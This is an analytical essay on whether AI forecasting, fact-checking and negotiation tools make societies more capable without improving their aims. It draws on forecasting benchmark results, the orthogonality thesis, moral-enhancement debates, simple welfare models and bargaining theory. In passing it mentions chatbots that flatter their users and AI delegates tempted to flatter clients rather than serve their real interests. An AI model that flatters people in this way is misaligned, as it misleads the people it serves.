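# Whether AI tools for reasoning and coordination make societies more capable without making them better

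## What AI tools for reasoning, forecasting and coordination do

AI forecasting systems take a question about the future and return a probability. Imagine that one of them puts the chance of large protests over bread prices in a provincial capital next month at 80%. A famine-relief agency could use this forecast to truck grain into the province before the roads close. A government that wants to crush the protests could get the same forecast and spend the month bringing in riot police and arresting organisers. The example is plausible because ForecastBench, a leading public test of AI forecasters, draws some of its questions from ACLED, a database of battles, riots and protests, according to the research group Epoch AI.

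Most AI tools for helping people reason and act together fall into two kinds. Epistemic tools, such as forecasters, help people judge what is true or likely. Coordination tools help parties find, make and keep agreements. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that developers should speed up work on both kinds because people will need them to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. It also warns that small groups could use some coordination tools to gain power over everyone else.

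### Epistemic tools

Automated fact-checking is already in use on the social network X. Under the Community Notes scheme, users write short corrections to misleading posts, and X attaches a note only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. In 2025 bots began writing notes too. Their notes go through the same human vote, but a bot can draft one while the post is still spreading. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates that an AI-written note costs very roughly one to ten cents, which is too much to spend on each reader but almost nothing for a post that thousands will see.

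A reliability tracker assesses speakers rather than single posts. It gathers a politician's or pundit's past statements, picks out factual claims, predictions and promises, and compares them with primary sources or later events. Each kind of statement gets a separate score, so a reader might learn that a minister is usually right about figures but often misses promised deadlines. Early prototypes exist. Vague statements are hard to score, and on contested topics whoever runs the tracker has to decide whose account of the facts to accept, which gives them some power over other people's reputations.

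Forecasting systems are further along. A typical one is a language model plus a "scaffold", software that makes the model do research before it answers. The system from the start-up Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and discards stale or irrelevant results. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Simpler systems also perform respectably. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for bots, gives its house bots a summary of the news and a prompt that tells the model it is a forecaster interviewing for a job. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

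Scenario planning addresses the looser question of what might follow from a particular action. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) outlines a version in which the user describes a situation and a proposed action, language models play the main actors, and another model acts as game master, determining the outcome of each round of moves. The software runs the story hundreds of times and reports which outcomes recur and where the stories branched. It is hard to know how far to trust the results, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030 and any bias in the game master affects every story.

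### Coordination tools

Groups often miss agreements that would suit everyone because talking takes too long or nobody wants to reveal what they would accept. An AI mediator interviews each member privately, identifies where they agree, drafts a statement and revises it in response to their objections. The Habermas Machine, an experimental mediator from Google DeepMind, did a version of this in 2024.

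In negotiation by AI delegates, each party tells its own AI system what it wants and what it would give up. The delegates then bargain through a neutral mediator that can use both sides' confidential information without disclosing it. A seller who would accept 80 and a buyer who would pay 100 could reach a deal without either learning the other's limit. Both still have some incentive to misstate their limits, and economists have proved that no mediator can remove it completely in bargains of this kind without preventing some deals that would benefit both sides.

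In AI arbitration, the parties agree in their contract that an AI adjudicator will hear disputes. It collects documents and messages, questions both sides and gives a reasoned decision, which the parties can appeal to a human. Most of the gain would come from deals that nobody signs today because a dispute would cost more than the deal is worth.

Confidential monitoring lets parties check on each other without seeing each other's confidential information. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) groups it with arbitration as a way of building trust. Two countries that have agreed to limit a weapon could each admit an AI inspector to their laboratories and have it report only whether they have kept to the limit. A human inspector might also tell their own government about whatever else they saw there.

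Diplomats have the problem that these tools address. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, told a panel covered in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) that the agency's recommendation on AI ethics had meant processing 55,000 public comments and mapping the positions of 193 countries. Harvard's Belfer Center has started a project, MOVE 37, on how AI could help with negotiations like that. But an AI delegate for a high-stakes negotiation would need better security than anyone can now offer, and it would have to serve its client's real interests even when flattering the client is easier. People can already try the tools on small matters, but it will be some time before they can trust one with a treaty.

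### How good the forecasters are at the end of 2026

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to measure, because events settle the answer. ForecastBench uses two sorts of question. Software writes "dataset" questions from running data series, such as share prices or ACLED's event counts. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. The scoring starts from the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. ForecastBench adjusts this for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

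index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100. Someone who answers 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50.

The human benchmark is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone with an exceptional forecasting record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. A score of 68.9 is much better than guessing but far from perfect foresight. A forecaster would also get it by assigning a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events that all happened.

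The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error. By July, a little earlier than projected, Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

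Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It says that teams that discuss and revise do better. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. When the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, the system matched the market, partly by relying on it, while superforecasters had beaten the market.

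The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the old baseline is a weakness. Metaculus's contests avoid this problem by having ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same months. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots, then compares the combined forecast of the professionals with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

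| Contest | Bot team's average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 times in 100. The result does not refute Good Judgment's point about teams, because combining forecasts is different from having ten people debate a question. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The bots also vary widely in quality. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a user who picks a bot at random should not expect it to forecast as well as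 an expert.

In the Metaculus Cup, where bots and humans compete on one leaderboard, a bot was in first place on 20 August and bots held five of the top ten spots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported this after having written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. (He works with Preseen, a start-up that sells AI forecasts.)

These results cover questions about whether something will happen. The agency and the government in the opening case would also want to know what happens to the protests if they send grain or police. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute and reports that AI systems did markedly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed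 top superforecasters. Causal questions are harder still. A forecaster may correctly expect trouble wherever the government sends police, but only because the government sends police where it expects trouble. Forecasts about AI itself have also gone badly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI had solved one by November.

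People are using the AI forecasters anyway, partly because of cost. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, while an AI system will take any question immediately. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor the health of American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents predictions from three start-ups, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of experts.

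### Competence, values and factual beliefs

Competence is how well a person, institution or society achieves its aims. Values are the ultimate aims and moral commitments that guide an actor, as distinct from its beliefs about facts. Collective epistemics is how well a group finds out what is true, shares it and acts on it. Better collective epistemics usually raises competence. So does better coordination, because a group may know what to do and still fail to get its members to do it. The 80% forecast makes both the relief agency and the government more competent without changing their values.

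A society's aims are harder to identify than those of an agency with a mandate, because a society's members want incompatible things. A tool might make one faction far more competent while making the society worse at getting what most of its members want.

The line between values and factual beliefs is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A councillor might vote against a clinic that would give clean needles to people who inject drugs. If she objects because she believes the clinic would increase drug use, that is a factual belief, and a good evidence review could change her vote. But if she thinks public money should never assist drug use, however many infections the clinic prevents, she would still vote no after reading a flawless review, perhaps with better arguments. One test is whether she would change her vote if her factual beliefs turned out to be wrong.

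The test separates disagreements that an epistemic tool can settle from those it can't, but it does not always give a clear answer. The councillor may hold both objections and not know which one explains her opposition. She may have come to believe that needle clinics increase drug use because she already disliked them. Some convictions that look like pure values also depend on factual beliefs. A person who sees nothing wrong with how fishing boats kill their catch may simply believe that fish feel no pain.

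### The question and three answers to it

Could AI tools for reasoning and coordination raise a society's competence more than its moral quality, and when would that do harm? It could do harm if people with bad aims became better at achieving them, if dangerous technology arrived sooner, or if some groups learned to act together against others. Judging moral quality requires a standard. The opening case contrasts good with bad only if we assume that feeding hungry people is good and that a government should not crush protests. Most readers will accept both assumptions, but an official who regards the protesters as traitors would not accept the second.

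The problem of competence without better values arises even if every tool works as its makers promise, and it gets worse as the tools improve. People often confuse it with the worry that AI will damage people's judgement and make their beliefs less accurate, for instance through fabricated images or chatbots that flatter their users. It is also different from the problem of whether AI systems themselves have good values. The forecaster in the opening case answers honestly and has no harmful aims, and the harm comes from what the government does with the answer.

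Some people think the tools serve good and bad aims alike, so spreading them helps everyone get what they want but doesn't improve their aims. Others think the tools do good on balance, because much harm comes from mistakes and from failures to cooperate that nobody wanted. Still others think people should build only the tools that help good uses more than bad ones.

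## The argument that better tools serve good and bad aims alike

In the bread-price case, the relief agency and the government can use the same forecast equally well. People who think the tools serve good and bad aims alike regard this case as typical. They need not expect a bad result, because the result depends on what people in a society, especially the powerful, already want and on who gains most from the tools.

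### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

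Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly being good at predicting, planning and choosing means. The thesis is then hard to deny, since an agent can search for the best plan whatever the plan is for. Even a truly intelligent agent might not discover what is right and then want to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and still not care. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might plan superbly but be unable to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example,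 schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays.

Bostrom admits some exceptions, since a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Both philosophers discuss which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are common, so the thesis could be true even if competence and decency usually go together in humans. It only rules out assuming, without further evidence, that a tool that helps people reason will also make them want better things.

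Bostrom gives one reason to expect aims to last. An agent that wants something has a motive to keep wanting it, because a future self with other goals would not finish pursuing it. A ministry that became better at planning might also become better at protecting its mission from reformers. This reasoning is weaker for people, who often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are.

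Some evidence from human psychology suggests that ability can make people with bad aims more harmful. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, by Althaus and Baumann, discusses a standard psychopathy checklist with two groups of items, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, quick anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann judge that people who score high on cruelty but low on impulsiveness are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. Cruel people who are impulsive tend to end up in prison, while those with self-control can hide their character and rise to power. Self-control, a virtue in most people, makes a cruel leader more effective. Althaus and Baumann also cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, but they acknowledge that the history is hard to interpret, because political instability and extremist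 ideology may explain much of the harm, and historians are more likely to notice cruelty in leaders who caused catastrophes.

### Whether it is easier to harm than to benefit

Even if competence serves every aim equally, a given amount of it could do more damage in bad hands than good in decent ones. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that it does. They were writing about cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, implants or genetic changes that help people think, but their argument depends only on what cleverer people could do, so it applies to software too.

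In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) quotes in full an argument by Persson and Savulescu, then attacks it. They argue that causing great harm is much easier than producing an equally great benefit, and that scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows smaller and smaller groups to harm millions of people. In a population as large as ours, a few people will want to, and nobody can yet improve human morality enough to guarantee that no one will. Persson and Savulescu conclude that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and that cognitive enhancement makes this problem worse until someone finds an effective way to make people morally better.

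Harris first disputes the opening claim. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shootings, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that people can almost never save that many lives so quickly. Harris calls this absurd. In December 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit leapt on a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved most of the 290 people on board. Harris also cites vaccines. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people, and its eradication still saves lives every year.

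Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that the passenger could save the plane only because someone else had brought a bomb onto it. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today, but chances to rescue a crowd are rare, and the rescuer can't arrange them. The World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, a virus that spreads by itself. Persson and Savulescu seem to be right about how often these opportunities arise.

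They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed but needs nearly all of them to stand. On this view, a killer takes away a person's whole future, but a rescuer supplies only one of the countless things that future needs and can't claim credit for all of it. This is less convincing, because it fits badly with their own definition of a benefit, which is leaving a person better off than they would have been without the act. By that definition, a passer-by who pulls a drowning child from a river gives her all the years she goes on to live, which are the same years a murderer would have taken. This is true even if many others share the credit for those years.

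Harris has two better objections. The first is that carelessness may be as likely as malice to cause a catastrophe, and kinder people would not necessarily be more careful, whereas people who think better might be. The second is that delay costs lives, because people die every day of things that faster science would have prevented. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed to wait and had claimed only that progress was for the worse in one respect. In later work they speculated that technological progress has been for the worse overall since humans gained the means to destroy all life, and will be for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. Even so, they want research to continue, since any biological method of improving people's morals will have to come from science. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that, for the same reason, the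 original proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement itself.

The claim about harm probably applies to some uses of AI tools much more than others. Violence and sabotage are often easier than the work they undo. But running an efficient secret police or keeping a price-fixing ring together takes long, laborious work, much like running good hospitals. There is no obvious reason why a better forecaster or mediator would help harmful projects of this kind more than good ones.

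### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Some writers accept that competence can serve any aim and have tried to work out which actors are safe to help. Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain (2020), in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, describe every actor, from a single person to humanity as a whole, by the three qualities in their title. Benevolence is how well an actor's moral values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. An official who cares deeply about her country's living citizens but about nobody else would score only in the middle. Intelligence includes any mental ability or factual belief that helps an actor make and carry out plans. Their examples include forecasting and coordinating with others, so the tools in this report would raise it. Power is whatever else helps, such as money, political office or physical force.

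Aird and Shovelain imagine a leader whose group is stranded on an island with a lush forest and a pit of lava. A kind leader with a bad sense of direction may march everyone into the lava. Better information would help her change course, but a more commanding voice would only get the group there sooner. They therefore think that raising an actor's benevolence is almost always safe, raising intelligence is often good, and raising power is the riskiest of the three. But if the leader wants the group to end up in the lava, better information makes her more dangerous.

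That is their threshold of benevolence. Above it, making an actor more intelligent does good, and below it, harm. In both cases the effect grows with the actor's power. They don't know where the threshold lies, and they think it moves with the kind of help on offer. A merely self-interested army might safely learn more about which global problems matter most, for instance, but not about biotechnology. This makes the rule harder to use, because an actor who is safe to help with one thing may be dangerous to help with another. (In a comment on Aird and Shovelain's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman urged more attention to tools that favour correct views whoever uses them.)

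Lizka Vaintrob (2021), in *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”*, puts a similar idea into a formula. She was finishing a project on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and had become unsure how supporting such a general tool would do good. Her formula for an institution is:

benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

The other factors include how much power the institution has. Because the factors are multiplied together, an institution with excellent aims and hopeless management does little good, but would do much more with better management. Alignment can also be negative, as with a company that wants only to open giant factory farms. If animal suffering matters morally, that company would cause more suffering by making better decisions.

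Vaintrob uses the formula to separate two kinds of work that often share a name. Value-neutral improvement gives better methods to whoever will use them. Value-oriented improvement either helps only institutions whose aims are already good or tries to make institutions' aims better. She prefers the value-oriented kind, although she guesses that the average institution's aims are slightly good, since institutions exist to benefit somebody and seldom set out to hurt anyone. She worries that a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the rest. She also doubts that well-meaning institutions adopt new methods first, and would assume that early adoption is more or less random with respect to values. This is her impression from knowing of efficient harmful institutions and slow, benign ones, and she presents no data for it.

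### A model of what a tool does to a society

Vaintrob's formula covers one institution at a time. Adding up the results for every actor gives a simple model of a whole society:

V = sum of (p × a × q)

Here p is an actor's share of power, and the shares add up to 1. The variable a measures how well the actor's aims align with the good of everyone affected, from −1 (wholly opposed) to +1 (wholly aligned). Decision quality, q, is set at 1 before the tools arrive. V is the total benefit, which is negative when the actors together do more harm than good.

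Suppose that a tool raises each actor's decision quality by some amount Δq and leaves everyone's aims alone. V then changes by the sum of p × a × Δq, which is the average of a × Δq with powerful actors counting for more. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

change in V = mean(a) × mean(Δq) + cov(a, Δq)

The first term multiplies the society's average alignment by the average gain from the tool. The covariance is positive if actors with better aims gain more, negative if actors with worse aims gain more, and zero if gains are unrelated to aims.

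In these terms, people who think the tools serve good and bad aims alike are assuming that the tools leave a unchanged and that the covariance is about zero. A tool then does good in a society whose power-weighted average alignment is already positive and harm in one where it is negative.

A hypothetical country has three actors, judged by the welfare of everyone who lives there. The last three columns give each actor's contribution to V before the tools arrive, after every actor gains 0.5 in decision quality, and after the militia gains 1.0 while the others gain 0.3.

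| Actor | Power | Alignment | Before | Equal gains | Militia gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| Mining company | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| Militia | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.160 | −0.240 | −0.320 |
| Total (V) | 1.0 | | 0.070 | 0.105 | −0.021 |

With equal gains, V rises by 0.035, even though the militia does 50% more damage. When the militia gains most, V falls by 0.091, leaving the country worse off than it would be without the tools. The average gain in that case is 0.44, so the first term of the formula still adds about 0.031, but the covariance subtracts about 0.122. If the government and the company gain equally, the tool does net harm only when the militia gains more than about 1.44 times as much as they do.

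Average competence rises nearly as much in the harmful case as in the beneficial one, and values don't improve in either. So competence can grow faster than values without making a society worse. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes Persson and Savulescu as arguing that humanity must narrow the gap between its collective cognitive and moral abilities. In this model, whether a tool does good or harm depends on what the actors currently want, how much each gains, and whether their aims change, not on the size of such a gap.

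If aims do change, by an amount Δa for each actor, the formula gets two more terms:

change in V = mean(a × Δq) + mean(q × Δa) + mean(Δa × Δq)

The middle term is the benefit of better aims at the old level of competence. The last is the extra benefit of pursuing those aims with the new tools, so an improvement in aims is worth more once everybody is better at pursuing them. If everyone's alignment had risen by about 0.063 in the case where the militia gains most, the middle term would add 0.063 and the last about 0.028, which together cancel the loss of 0.091. If only the militia's aims improved, its alignment would have to rise from −0.8 to about −0.57 to cancel the loss. It is hard to say whether such changes are large, since nobody can measure a real militia's alignment on this scale.

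The model can also include Persson and Savulescu's claim that doing harm is easier than doing good. If a given amount of competence does twice as much harm in the militia's hands as it does good elsewhere, the militia's starting contribution becomes −0.32 and V starts at −0.09. Equal gains of 0.5 then lower V by another 0.045. Someone who accepts the claim in this form should be much more worried about giving everyone the same tools.

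### What the model leaves out

The biggest simplification is probably that each actor's power stays fixed. Competent actors gain power by winning contracts, elections and wars. Vaintrob recognises that better decisions help determine which institutions survive, though she thinks such effects are extremely hard to predict. These effects could easily be larger than the direct ones. If the tools let the militia take 0.1 of the country's power from the government, V falls from 0.07 to −0.05 without any change in decision quality. Average alignment is then negative, so even equally shared tools do harm from then on.

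The actors in the model also never interfere with one another. In practice, a relief agency with a perfect forecast can't deliver grain if the police have used the same forecast to close the roads first. Two rival armies that both get better at planning may spend a great deal of public money without changing their relative strength.

Scoring each actor's aims with a single number also hides differences within the actor. A government can run good hospitals and brutal prisons, and a tool that only the prison service uses should be judged by the prison service's aims, not the government's average. Aird and Shovelain's example of an army that is safe with one kind of knowledge and dangerous with another raises the same difficulty. They add that a group's benevolence may not be the sum or average of its members' benevolence, since a company can pursue a goal that is nobody's main goal.

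Decision quality can also be negative. Vaintrob imagines an animal-welfare group so inept that it turns the public against animals. The group needs competence, and nobler aims could make matters worse by leading it to try harder. She suspects that such groups are rare or short-lived.

Even whether an actor's alignment is positive or negative can depend on the moral standard. A person who counts the suffering of farmed animals may judge a meat company's alignment to be negative, while a person who doesn't may judge it to be positive.

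### When one actor is enough

V also adds up harms and benefits as though enough benefit could always make up for the harm. That breaks down if one actor can cause a catastrophe from which society doesn't recover. Suppose that N actors are each capable of causing one, and that each has a small chance r of doing so in any year, independently of the others. Then:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If r is 0.01%, 10 capable actors create a risk of about 0.1% a year. With 1,000, the risk is about 9.5% a year, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within seven years. The formula doesn't include the good these actors do, so a society could be in great danger even if its members' aims were excellent on average.

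Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this formula to estimate how long a technological civilisation might last. For small risks, the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by N × r. To get a rough figure for how many people might be able to use some future genetic technique to end civilisation, Sotos, a physician, counted those who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. This gives a median survival time of 3.8 years. With only 2,755 capable people, the median is 251 years.

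The 3.8-year estimate is hard to believe. If it had applied since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until now. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques is very different from being able to build and spread such a weapon. But the exact number of capable actors matters less than the fact that the risk grows almost in proportion to it, at least while the risk is small. Sotos also points out that it is optimistic to assume everyone is equally likely to use the technique. Somebody who learns it in order to use it has a chance close to 1 of doing so, and one such person is enough to cause the catastrophe.

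In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that a bomb needs only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Scientists try and fail to keep the secret, and people begin destroying cities. Real bombs require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have them. Bostrom thinks it was luck that they are so hard to make. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". They have always been too few and too weak to do it, but a cheap and destructive enough technology would let even a small number of them succeed.

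AI forecasters and mediators don't teach anyone how to make a weapon, so the argument applies to them only if poor reasoning or poor organisation has been holding back people who want to do harm. That may be true of some groups. A conspiracy that already has the necessary science might still fail because its members quarrel or can't trust one another.

One reply is that the same tools also help people trying to prevent catastrophes. Forecasters could warn health agencies of an outbreak earlier, and confidential monitoring could make laboratories more willing to accept inspections. In the formula, better defence can reduce N as well as r, because Sotos counts only actors who could succeed against existing defences. Harris argues similarly that better science might produce a vaccine against engineered smallpox in time. Persson and Savulescu doubted this, citing an Ebola vaccine that worked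 in monkeys only if given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators approved a preventive Ebola vaccine for people in 2019, so Harris's optimism has held up better on that example.

Still, if the number of capable actors grows from 10 to 1,000, defenders would have to cut each actor's chance, r, a hundredfold to keep the total risk at 0.1% a year. Tools that prevent mistakes could help, since r covers accidents as well as attacks. If nine-tenths of each actor's risk came from accidents and the tools prevented all of them, the risk from 1,000 actors would fall from 9.5% to about 1% a year, which is still ten times the risk from the original 10.

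Tools that speed up offensive and defensive technology equally could still leave dangerous gaps if defenses arrive late or not at all. Bostrom describes a period of vulnerability as ending when people can afford a technology that stops the damage, but he thinks there may never be one for nuclear explosions. Sotos expects defensive technology to generally lag behind offensive technology.

Another way to lower the risk is to change what the most dangerous people want. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, responding to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. This would change the aims of a few people, unlike the small, uniform improvement that rescued the country with the militia. Suppose that the whole 9.5% risk comes from 20 of the 1,000 capable actors, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Deradicalising ten of them would cut the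 risk to about 4.9%, while improving the values of the other 980 would not reduce it.

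## The argument that better tools do more good than harm

Optimists about the tools can accept the orthogonality thesis, because their claim is about people as they are. They argue that most people don't want to hurt anyone and would have avoided much of the harm they do if they had known more or managed to strike a deal.

80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on how to do good with their careers, makes a fairly cautious version of this argument in its 2025 article *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It guesses that genuinely malicious actors are "just not that common", and thinks most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the effects of their actions, or miss a solution that would be better for everyone. Its examples include institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades and wars that all sides later regretted. AI tools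 for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation address these failings, so 80,000 Hours expects them to prevent more bad outcomes than they enable.

It presents this as a rule of thumb that depends on people usually meaning well, and it acknowledges that some tools will be exceptions. 80,000 Hours wants many people to have these tools because a group with better ones could use them against other groups and, in the extreme case, seize power. In a footnote, it discusses a warning from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin says that everyone coordinating with everyone is much better than everyone acting only for themselves, but that each step towards more coordination isn't necessarily an improvement.

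Even if malice is rare, the argument has two gaps. First, a few actors can do enough harm to outweigh everyone else's gains, as the militia did in the hypothetical country.

The argument also misses that people can do harm knowingly but without malice. In another footnote, 80,000 Hours suggests that companies usually pollute rivers because of some failure in fact-checking, prediction or negotiation. A factory might save 2 million a year by dumping waste that costs 10,000 people downstream 500 each, or 5 million in all. Its owner need not dislike these people or have miscalculated. One could still call this a failed negotiation, because if each person downstream paid 300, the factory would receive 3 million to stop and both sides would be better off. An AI mediator might even make it practical for 10,000 people to agree on such an offer. But they would be paying not to be poisoned, and anyone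 who thinks they have a right to clean water will say the real problem was the owner's indifference.

### Fewer mistakes

The most straightforward benefit of better tools is that they help people with decent aims avoid mistakes. Suppose a health minister can spend 10 million on vaccine to prevent a possible outbreak that would cost 100 million. She should buy the vaccine if the chance of an outbreak is above 10%. If the true chance is 30% but her advisers tell her 5%, she won't buy it, and the country will lose 30 million on average instead of the 10 million for the vaccine. A better forecast would save an average of 20 million for people she already wants to help.

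The optimists don't need to assume that most people are good to expect this benefit, at least where the people who make a mistake also suffer from it. The owner of a chemical plant may care nothing for the neighbours and still not want the plant to explode. Financial crashes, epidemics and accidental wars also tend to hurt the people who cause them. Selfish people will use a good forecaster to avoid these disasters, which will make everyone nearby safer. The argument doesn't cover a factory owner who dumps waste, because the damage happens to somebody else.

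Some mistakes also protect people. A dictator whose officials tell him only what he wants to hear may not notice a revolt until it is too late to crush it. Accurate forecasts that would correct a minister's bad advice would also help the dictator spot the revolt in time.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that the benefits of AI for decision-making could well exceed the costs if people handle the risks properly. Its guess is that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because people may distrust the advice and government procurement rules may keep it out of the most important decisions. But it also recommends giving power to people who are cooperative, humble and concerned for all of society, because the outcome might depend heavily on who makes the key decisions. This recommendation suggests that better information is not enough.

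### Avoiding fights that cost both sides

War is probably the optimists' best example of harm that better information and bargaining could prevent. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off if they could agree beforehand on the division they expect it to produce.

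Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 20. A country with a chance p of winning can expect 100p − 20 from fighting, so it won't accept less in a negotiation. If both countries put their chances at 50%, each expects 30 from war, and any split that gives each at least 30 is at least as good for both as fighting.

But if one country believes it has an 80% chance of winning and the other believes it has 70%, they demand at least 60 and 50. That adds up to 110, and there is only 100 to divide, so no deal exists. In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each side gives itself, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war to each, a deal is possible when:

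p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 + (c₁ + c₂) / 100

With costs of 20 each, the estimates can add up to as much as 1.4. A forecaster therefore doesn't have to make the two sides agree. If it brought them down from 80% and 70% to 72% and 65%, they would demand 52 and 45, and there would be just enough room for a settlement. (This treats leaders as caring only about the average result. Leaders who dislike gambling would settle for less.)

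Whether an AI forecaster could do this depends on why the two sides disagree. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders would reach the same estimate if they had the same information, so disagreement between them must come from private information. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff or keep quiet. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia about how good the Japanese army had become. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

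Fearon also proves, in a simple bargaining model, that statements that carry no penalty for the speaker leave the risk of war unchanged. If tough talk won concessions, every country would talk tough, and nobody could learn anything from it. An AI forecaster with only public information would have been in much the same position as the Russians. A confidential mediator might do better if it could inspect both armies and publish only each side's odds of winning. It would have to check what governments told it, because a government that would lie to its enemy would also lie to the mediator.

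A passage near the end of Fearon's paper is more encouraging for the optimists. If secrets were the main cause of these disagreements, a leader whose opponent refused to back down should often conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning that way in an international crisis. He suggests that the cause may more often be limited reasoning, because war is so complicated that analysts reach different conclusions. A forecaster could help correct limited reasoning without learning either side's secrets.

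### What accurate forecasts do not fix

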